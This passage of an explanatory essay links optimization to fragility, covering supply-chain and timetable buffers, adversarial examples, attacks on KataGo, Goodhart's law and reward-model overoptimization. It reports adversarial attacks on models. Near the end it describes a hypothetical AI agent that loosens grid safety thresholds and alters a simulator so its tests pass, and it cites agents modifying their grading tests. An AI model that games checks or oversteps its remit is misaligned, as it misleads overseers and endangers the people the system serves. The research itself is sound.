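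Martin and colleagues found a critical stock level, κ_c, that depends on the size of the productivity shocks, σ. A large economy fluctuates around a steady level of output if stocks are above κ_c, but if they are below it, the economy almost surely collapses after a finite time, and every firm's production falls to practically zero for good. As stocks approach κ_c from above, total output becomes more volatile, even though each shock hits only one firm.

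In the main simulations, with κ at 2.6, the critical σ is about 0.78. At that level nearly one firm in five has less than half its usual productivity in any given period, so these stocks can absorb very large shocks. When σ is above about 1, no amount of stock is enough.

For goods that spoil almost completely in each period, there is an approximate formula. If K is the number of suppliers per firm, the smallest safe stock, measured in periods of planned production, is

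exp(2σ √(ln K)).

With six suppliers and σ at 0.26, firms need about two periods' worth of inputs, or about four if the shocks are twice as large.

Larger stocks are not always safer. With the main simulations' settings, the steady state can begin to oscillate once κ exceeds 5, even without shocks. When a firm with a large stock target changes its planned output, its orders change by a larger amount, much as the controllers in the section on Bode's integral can amplify the disturbances they correct.

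The fragile regime disappears when firms have enough alternative suppliers for a critical input and can switch to them before a crisis has spread, although some extra volatility remains if stocks are low. A supplier that can serve any of several customers is like the fire crew that could reach any of the three strips of woodland.

*Critical demand in a stochastic model of flows in supply networks* (2025) finds a similar threshold. It simulates a network that supplies a single firm selling to consumers, and finds a critical level of demand at which unmet orders grow without limit. Buffer stocks also make this network more resilient, at a cost.

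### Time buffers

A timetable protects itself with spare minutes instead of spare goods. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, studied how delays spread when each task has to wait for several others. A train, for example, needs both its carriages and its crew to arrive. The delay of task i at step n + 1 is

τᵢ(n+1) = [maxⱼ τⱼ(n) − B]⁺ + εᵢ.

Here maxⱼ τⱼ(n) is the longest delay among the tasks that task i waits for, B is the time buffer in the schedule, and εᵢ is a new random delay. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero, so a buffer can absorb a delay but cannot make a task start early.

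If each task waits for K others, chosen at random at every step, and the new delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of one minute, the critical buffer B_c satisfies

B_c exp(1 − B_c) = 1/K.

With K = 1, B_c is one minute, the same as the average new delay. It rises to about 2.7 minutes with K = 2 and about 4.9 with K = 10, because a task takes on the longest delay among the tasks it waits for. Delays die out if B is larger than B_c, but if B is smaller, the average delay grows by B_c − B at every step. With K = 10, a schedule with a buffer of 5 minutes is stable, but if the operator cuts the buffer to 4.4 minutes, the average delay grows by about half a minute per step and reaches roughly 49 minutes after 100 steps.

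The formula holds only for an idealized, very large system, though Moran and colleagues report the same kind of transition when they run the model on real production networks. The formula also leaves out operators' ability to cancel trains and reset the timetable.

### Does competition really lead to the threshold?

*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) argues that shortsighted local cost-cutting may push a whole system to its critical point without anyone intending it. Trimming a buffer does little harm while the buffer stays well above the critical size, so organizations see the savings but not the danger. This is a form of self-organized criticality in which competition drives the system to its critical point, as falling sand does in the classic sandpile model.

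Neither the inventory model nor the delay model includes this step. Martin and colleagues set κ by hand and leave out the cost of holding stock. They argue separately that this cost would tempt firms to hold less stock.

Competition may not push firms all the way to the threshold κ_c, because a firm that runs out of inputs loses its own sales. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that French firms with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost more output during the Covid-19 disruptions. Firms therefore have a private reason to hold stock, just as the forest owners who could not rely on their neighbors cut their own firebreaks. Firms might also take the growing volatility near κ_c as a warning. Competition would push an economy over the threshold only if firms underrated rare shortages or bore only a small part of the damage they pass on.

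Bouchaud (2026) argues in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* that firms underrate the risk of crises. Just above the crisis threshold, he says, crises are so rare that firms are tempted to cut their stocks further. He describes a cycle in which operators cut time buffers until a major breakdown occurs, regulators step in, and the cutting starts again.

Bouchaud, who helped develop both models, calls the models he reviews "plausible generative scenarios" and says there is "no smoking gun", meaning no precise prediction that data have clearly confirmed. He also gives a competing explanation, that an economy could generate its own cycles or chaos far from any critical point, which would not necessarily produce heavy tails or long-lasting correlations. The closest measurements he cites are of prices, not inventories, and suggest that each price change by a firm sets off about 0.9 others, close to the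 critical value of 1.

He cites Carlson and Doyle to support the claim that efficiency and resilience generally conflict, but his mechanism differs from theirs. In the PLR model, large losses occur because the designer protects unequally. In the inventory model, all the firms are alike and face the same kind of shock, but the whole economy can collapse because every firm depends on others.

### Drift and deliberate design

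The HOT designer has weighed and accepted every rare loss, so shrinking the largest loss raises the average loss. An organization that has drifted, cutting its buffers a little each year because nothing went wrong, has not weighed these losses, so restoring some protection may reduce both the largest loss and the average. On the line of 10,000 squares, keeping one square in 100 empty would raise the share of surviving trees from half or less to about 98%.

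Every owner on that line already knows the probabilities and plants anyway, so better forecasts would not help. The owners need a rule that binds all of them, so that nobody gains by breaking it alone. Hares need someone to judge them over a longer period. Bouchaud recommends that operators and regulators add an explicit measure of robustness to whatever they optimize, and accepts that this will raise costs in normal times. He also sees the effect of supplier diversification as a hint that the fragility is an avoidable design choice.

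It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a fragile system was designed that way or drifted there. Zhou and colleagues note that an engineer willing to risk disaster for better short-term performance could build a hare-like grid on purpose. That grid would look much like one that had drifted into the same design, so an investigator would have to find out whether anyone had estimated the rare loss before cutting the protection against it.

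## Are trained AI models fragile because they are optimized?

An investigator may struggle to find out what the builders of a power grid were optimizing, but AI developers write their objective down. A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ, and training changes them to make the average loss on a large collection of examples as small as possible:

minimize E[L(x, y; θ)].

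Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the correct answer, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over the training examples. The PLR model's expected loss, Σ pᵢlᵢ, has the same form, and the training data correspond to the distribution the system is designed for.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes one way this can make a model fragile. High accuracy on a fixed distribution often depends on shortcuts, which are correlations that hold only in the surroundings the data came from. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, for example, a model may learn to look for grass and then miss a cow on a beach. (Some developers minimize the loss on the worst-performing group of examples to prevent this.)

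### Changes too small to notice

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to cause the worst possible error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that many kinds of model give wrong answers to such inputs with high confidence. They attributed this to the models' nearly linear behavior. A model that adds up thousands of numbers also adds up thousands of tiny changes, and the total can be large if all the changes push the output in the same direction.

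*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. A normally trained network classified 93.8% of new photographs correctly. When an attacker could change each color value of each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, the network misclassified every photograph.

The usual defense is adversarial training, which replaces the average loss with the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

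minimize E[max L(x + δ, y; θ)], with the maximum over all allowed changes δ.

At each step, the training program searches for the change to the input that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed input. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.5% but lowered accuracy on unchanged inputs to 83.5%.

Both networks had the same design and data, so the comparison meets the condition for claim B. The network tuned to ordinary photographs does worse under attack than the adversarially trained network, which is less closely tuned to them. As in the woodland example, the tuned design is still the better choice while the unplanned disturbance is rare. The adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall only if an attacker alters more than about 19% of the photographs. Yang and colleagues note that a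 self-driving car will seldom encounter an altered street sign, so its designer might be tempted to forgo robustness.

Unlike a spark, an attacker studies the design and strikes where it is weakest, so even a very accurate estimate of how often natural errors occur would poorly predict the loss.

### One reliable clue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the most accurate classifier is bound to be fragile. Each example belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has two kinds of clue:

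- x₁ equals y with probability p, and otherwise equals −y;
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} each follow a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 0.95, so the reliable clue x₁ gives the right class 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak clues with η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak clue is right only about 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses this average and ignores x₁ is right about 99.9% of the time.

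Suppose an attacker can shift every clue by up to 0.06, which is 2η. This barely affects x₁, whose value is 1 or −1. But the attack moves the average of the weak clues from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

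(p / (1 − p)) × δ.

When x₁ is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples gets at most 19% right under attack, because it can't tell some attacked examples from ordinary examples of the other class. Suppose x₁ correctly indicates +1 and the attacker has pushed the weak clues toward −1. The result looks exactly like an ordinary example of class −1 whose x₁ is wrong, so the classifier must give both the same answer. The weak clues as a group disagree with x₁ in about 5% of ordinary examples, where the weak clues are right, and in about 95% of attacked examples, where x₁ is right. A classifier that errs on only 1% of ordinary examples can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these disagreements, and a fifth of 95% is 19% of attacked examples.

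This is close to the reasoning behind HOT. The most accurate classifier misclassifies a kind of input that almost never occurs in the distribution it was designed for. The attack makes that input common, which is the case where the misallocation formula gives large losses. But the designer here has unlimited data and knows the distribution perfectly. The conflict comes from the distribution itself and would disappear if x₁ were always right.

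### Two parts of the error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the mistakes a classifier makes anyway from those an attacker adds. Their classifier computes a score f(x) and uses its sign as the predicted class. The natural error, R_nat, is the chance of a mistake on an ordinary input. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the chance that the classifier gets an input right but would change its answer after some change of size ε or less. The robust error is their sum:

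R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f).

For the CIFAR-10 networks of Yang and colleagues, the two parts were as follows.

| Training method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.2% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 16.5% | 40.0% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 15.5% | 35.9% | 51.4% |
| TRADES with dropout | 15.3% | 32.4% | 47.7% |

TRADES is the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their theory. Counting mistakes directly is impractical during training, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count the same and so gives no hint about which way to adjust them. They therefore replaced the count with a smooth penalty φ, which is large when the score has the wrong sign, and proved that

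R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[max φ(f(X′) f(X) / λ)].

The left side is the robust error minus R*_nat, the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. On the right, R_φ(f) is the classifier's average penalty and R*_φ is the lowest possible average. The function ψ⁻¹ converts the excess penalty into an excess rate of mistakes. For the hinge loss, a common penalty, ψ⁻¹ leaves the value unchanged. The last term penalizes instability. Its maximum is over all inputs X′ within ε of X, and the penalty is large if the score at any of them has the opposite sign to the score at X. The positive number λ sets how much stability counts.

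TRADES minimizes a simplified version of the right-hand side, the average of φ(f(X)Y) + max φ(f(X) f(X′)/λ). A smaller λ gives a more stable classifier and usually a less accurate one. Zhang and colleagues gave an extreme example, a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between the two classes. The most accurate classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

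Both terms on the right of the bound can be small at once if the classes lie far apart, so the bound does not show that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Whether they conflict in practice depends on the data.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training photographs from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some color value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031, so two photographs from different classes would still be far apart even if an attacker moved them toward each other. Apart from a few duplicates and badly labeled images, the classes in the other collections were also well separated.

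Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an input that moves by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, because x₁ sometimes indicates the wrong class and bell curves extend indefinitely. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

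Their proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to find one. The classifier measures the distance to every possible photograph of a cat, while a developer has only a few thousand. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that even where a perfect, robust classifier exists, current models may owe their accuracy to fragile clues, and would lose some accuracy if robust training stopped them from using those clues.

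The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the main difficulty is generalizing from training photographs to new ones. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training photographs correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, one TRADES network trained with dropout reached 94.1% accuracy without an attack, close to the 96.7% of a normally trained network, but only 62.4% under attack.

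If the difficulty is generalization, more data should help. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that robust classifiers depend heavily on the amount of training data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, which uses unlabeled data. A normally trained model labels the extra inputs, and a new model learns to give the same answers to the original and altered versions. When Yang and colleagues tried the method without extra data, it did no better under attack than adversarial training and closed little of the gap.

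The largest result comes from a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 project trained this network on about 5 billion examples. The network correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary photographs and 71% of attacked ones, with attacks half as large as in the CIFAR-10 tests. Its boundary error was therefore about 13%. The project enlarged both the network and the data, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

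Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when examples were few, as it had for Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits. With more examples the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models were less accurate than normal ones on ordinary inputs. More data can therefore make a robust model more accurate and still leave it less accurate than a normal model trained on the same data.

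### Superhuman Go programs

Robustness should be easier to achieve in the board game Go. A program faces an opponent in every training game, and each move offers only a limited number of options. Perfect play would give an opponent nothing to exploit, so there is no fundamental trade-off between playing well on average and playing well against the worst-case opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by playing against itself. They trained adversarial programs only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. One of them won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program.

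The team then trained another adversary against the corrected program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole group. It won 97% of its games against the original KataGo at a search setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Human amateurs easily beat this adversary. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it loses the ring.

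KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The existing adversary then lost all 50 test games, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defenses. In one, a program and its adversary took turns improving for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

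| Program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
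| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Each defended program could also beat the adversaries it had trained against, but it could not handle new variants of the same trick that look much the same to people. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that always plays an opponent with the same habits may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes.

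In HOT terms, the ring positions are unplanned disturbances. The comparison with amateurs also supports claim B, since far weaker players can handle a disturbance that defeats a superhuman one. But earlier versions of KataGo are a better comparison, because they are less optimized versions of the same system, and they were not clearly safer. The adversary trained against the strongest version also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but it did badly against a still earlier one. An adversary trained against that earliest version did badly against the later ones, so each stage seems to have had its own weaknesses.

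### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the models with the best scores on their own distribution usually also do better than cruder models when the data change. If optimization for one distribution generally made models fragile, they should often do worse. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on new data from its training distribution and on data from a different one. The changed data included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, satellite images from later years, and animal photographs from cameras in new places.

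Almost every model lost accuracy on the changed data, but the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. The models fell close to a straight line when their accuracy on the changed data was plotted against their accuracy on the original data, using a suitable scale. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 for several sets of new photographs and 0.98 for the satellite images. For the animal photographs, it was 0.88 among models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 among the rest.

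The most useful evidence for judging HOT comes from following models through training. With the data and the network fixed, each further round of training fits the network more closely to the planned-for distribution. In tests on CIFAR-10 and four other pairs of data sets, accuracy on the changed data rose along with accuracy on the original data as training went on, and the models stayed on the same line relating the two.

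This counts against a general HOT reading, but less than it might seem. In the woodland example, the tuned split still did better than the equal split until about ten percentage points of probability had shifted. New photographs of the same ten categories may be a small shift of this kind, and an adversarial example may be a large one.

The linear relation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on a new one also fails in some cases. In one task, finding tumors in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better accuracy on their own distribution do worse on a different one. Shortcuts can have the same effect.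 Fragility of this kind seems to depend on what the training data contain as well as on how hard the developer optimizes.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

An early comparison of 18 image classifiers, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), found that smaller changes to an image fooled the more accurate ones. By its fitted curve, the change needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy was about a third the size of the change needed at 60%.

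Later tests on language models show no such simple relation. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters by adding short strings of text to their inputs. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. When the task was to detect spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. None of the models had gone through safety training. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to become robust. At every size tested, doubling the computing power of both attacker and defender favored the attacker, though this advantage shrank as models grew.

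*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no clear pattern between size and robustness in three reward models. Reward models score other models' answers, and developers can over-optimize against them too. The middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust, but one type of attack worked better the larger the model was.

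Reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses to work through a problem before answering, has a clearer effect. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. When a task had clear rules, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring a marked passage of text, longer reasoning often reduced the success of attacks almost to zero, without training against them. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance. It did not reliably help with ambiguous tasks, where people disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller public models, but longer reasoning made them more vulnerable when attackers could see it.

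McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, offer an explanation for the mixed results: extra computation helps more when the parts of the attacked input are closer to the training data. They compared three similar models that read both images and text but had received different amounts of adversarial training. An instruction to ignore text inside an image made the most robust model much harder to attack. It made little difference to the middle one, and the attack still succeeded against the model with no adversarial training. With smaller attacks, which kept the images closer to ordinary ones, extra computation also began to help the less robust models.

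Reasoning and search are like the fire crew that can reach any strip of woodland, because the model can use them on whatever input arrives. What the model learned during training is like the firebreaks. In the Go experiments, searching 2,400 times as many positions cut the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%, probably because KataGo evaluated the extra positions with the same flawed network.

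### The match with HOT, feature by feature

Trained models have no resource quite like the PLR model's R, because a network uses the same parameters for every input. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the limit is that identical inputs must get identical answers, and a larger budget would not help. In real image tasks, training data are closer to R, because larger training sets appear to reduce both natural and robust errors. The number of parameters fits less well, since larger language models are not reliably more robust.

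Specialized structure is easier to find. When Tsipras and colleagues trained simple classifiers on handwritten digits, the normal one gave some weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while the robust one ignored them. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal signals on two Go boards that were identical except for one stone that completed a ring. The signals differed strongly in a few places in the network, and later training on rings changed the same places. Unlike firebreaks, though, this structure does not limit damage. A classifier's reliance on thousands of weak clues improves its accuracy, but attackers exploit that same reliance.

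None of these experiments shows whether the losses are heavy-tailed. Most score each answer as right or wrong, so every mistake counts the same. The logarithmic loss that developers often use in training has no upper limit. If a program puts its chance of winning at 99% and then loses, its logarithmic loss is about 4.6, some 460 times what it would be after a win. Such errors could produce a heavy tail, but testing claim A would require a long record of ordinary use showing how much harm each error did, including the rare severe ones.

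The evidence on whether fragility grows with optimization differs by type of disturbance. Fitting a network more closely to its data usually improved its accuracy under the mild changes that Miller and colleagues studied. Under deliberate attack, a network trained only for ordinary accuracy did far worse than one trained for robustness. For HOT to explain this fragility, removing it should also reduce average performance when resources are limited. That is true in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues and partly true of today's image classifiers. It is not true of KataGo, which would win more games without its weakness.

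## Is this a form of Goodhart's law?

KataGo learned by beating copies of itself, but those wins were an imperfect measure of how well it would do against other opponents. They were a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the real goal. Goodhart's law is about the risk of optimizing a proxy, and its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

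Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- **Extremal:** at extreme values of the proxy, the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking the damage.
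- **Causal:** someone acts on the proxy in a way that cuts its connection to the goal. A teacher who changes test scores doesn't teach the students anything.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### Expected loss as a proxy

A HOT designer wants a small expected loss under the true probabilities p, but can only minimize it under the assumed probabilities p̂. The planned loss is therefore a proxy, and the misallocation formula, Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) lᵢ, gives its error.

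The table compares four ways of dividing the firebreaks in the woodland example, including the two cautious designs from the discussion of insurance. Each row has a lower planned loss than the one above it. The assumed chances of a spark are 0.90 by the road, 0.09 on the hillside and 0.01 in the valley.

| Design | Planned loss | Actual loss if the true chances are 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 | Actual loss if the true chances are 0.80, 0.09, 0.11 |
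|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimizes the average of (1 + l)³ | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| Minimizes the average of (1 + l)² | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.51 |
| Minimizes the average of l | 0.82 | 0.94 | 2.03 |

If the owner's estimates are off by one percentage point, the actual loss keeps falling as the owner optimizes further. If valley fires are 11 times as likely as the owner assumed, the actual loss falls at first and then rises above the loss from an equal split, while the planned loss keeps falling.

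This is mainly an extremal effect, because the plan becomes less reliable as the owner optimizes and the losses grow more unequal. Unlike the wind gauge, though, the probabilities are equally wrong for every design, and optimization changes only how much loss the error causes.

The other three types can also occur. An owner who estimates the probabilities from a short record of fires risks a regressional error. If a road that serves as a firebreak brings in campers who start fires, the effect is causal. The adversarial type includes an arsonist who looks for the valley with the fewest firebreaks, and someone who constructs adversarial examples to fool an image classifier. A change in climate after the owner has cut the firebreaks fits Goodhart's law less well, because optimization did not cause the error and only determined how much damage it would do.

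Some flaws in how a system is built also fit Goodhart's law, if the proxy is the system's performance in the designer's model. Doyle's LQG regulator is optimal in that model but can be unstable when it controls the real system.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone chooses between three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability, so no estimate is biased. The chooser takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is −1 only if all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is +1, so on average the chosen option looks 0.75 better than it is.

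*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average overestimate is about 1.54. The overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options lie further apart. A 2007 correction to the numbers in one of the paper's figures did not change this result.

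The same thing happens when many owners have identical woods where the true chance of a valley fire is 0.01. Suppose half of them estimate it at 0.001 and half at 0.019, and each adjusts the estimate for the road so that the chances add up to 1. The estimates are right on average. But the owners who guess low expect to lose 0.65 and lose 1.00, while those who guess high expect to lose 0.91 and lose 0.83. On average, the owners expect to lose 0.78 and lose 0.92. With the correct probabilities, both figures would be 0.82. The owners expect too small a loss because each builds fewer firebreaks where the estimate happens to be too low and counts the saving as real.

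The curse makes the result disappointing, but the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally reliable. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. For example, if the true values and the errors follow bell curves of the same width, an option that scores 2 above the average probably has a true value about 1 above it. An owner with no recorded fires in a valley could similarly adjust its estimated fire rate towards the rate in comparable valleys.

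### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a different error, an objective that leaves out some of the things people care about. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. An AI system optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can be negative, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The system then ends up with about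 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

They proved that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. Nearly the same argument gives the best division of resources in the PLR model, where protection moves to wherever an extra unit does the most good. Here, an extra unit spent on an omitted attribute does not raise the proxy.

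The loss can be unlimited if pushing any attribute ever higher eventually reduces the value of the other attributes by more than it adds, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In HOT, an event with an assumed probability of exactly zero is like an omitted attribute, and the designer leaves it unprotected. But a HOT designer still gives rare events some protection. If the owner put the chance of a valley fire at one in a million, the valley would still get about 0.08% of the firebreaks. The designer has also counted the valley's losses and decided that more protection isn't worth the extra firebreaks, while the recommendation system's objective contains no term for well-being.

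Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a case closer to infrastructure, in which a utility lets an AI agent control its power grid software and rewards it for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages become rarer, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The reward is based on the number of outages, so a regional blackout counts the same as a blown fuse on one street. A HOT operator would weight each outage by its size, and would loosen a threshold only if the savings outweighed the added risk of a blackout.

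Marklund and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes will do worse than an untrained one, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. A less capable system can do better with the same flawed objective. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. Real preferences are probably more regular, which would reduce the information needed.

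Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies: the AI system can leave unchanged any attributes the proxy omits, or people can update the proxy regularly. Under their assumptions, each remedy guarantees an improvement, and the two together lead to the best possible state. Updating works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Leaving the omitted attributes unchanged is hard in practice because nobody has a complete list of them.

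### Over-optimized reward models

Developers of language models often use a proxy called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the network scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the effects of optimizing too strongly against this proxy.

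Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the real goal and called them the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to train the language model itself.

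In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. To measure the amount of optimization, the team used the KL divergence, which shows how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, the gain in gold reward was

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the tail exponent and the β of the PLR model. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small d.

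Gao and colleagues related their constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's types of Goodhart's law. They attributed the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold rewards to regressional effects. Errors that follow a bell curve and are independent of quality would slow the rise in the gold reward but never reverse it, so they attributed the decline mainly to extremal effects. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true for very long ones. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial effects. That caveat is out of date, since Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of AI agents that modified the tests used to grade them.

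Later researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on lists of grading criteria, and on medical questions the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

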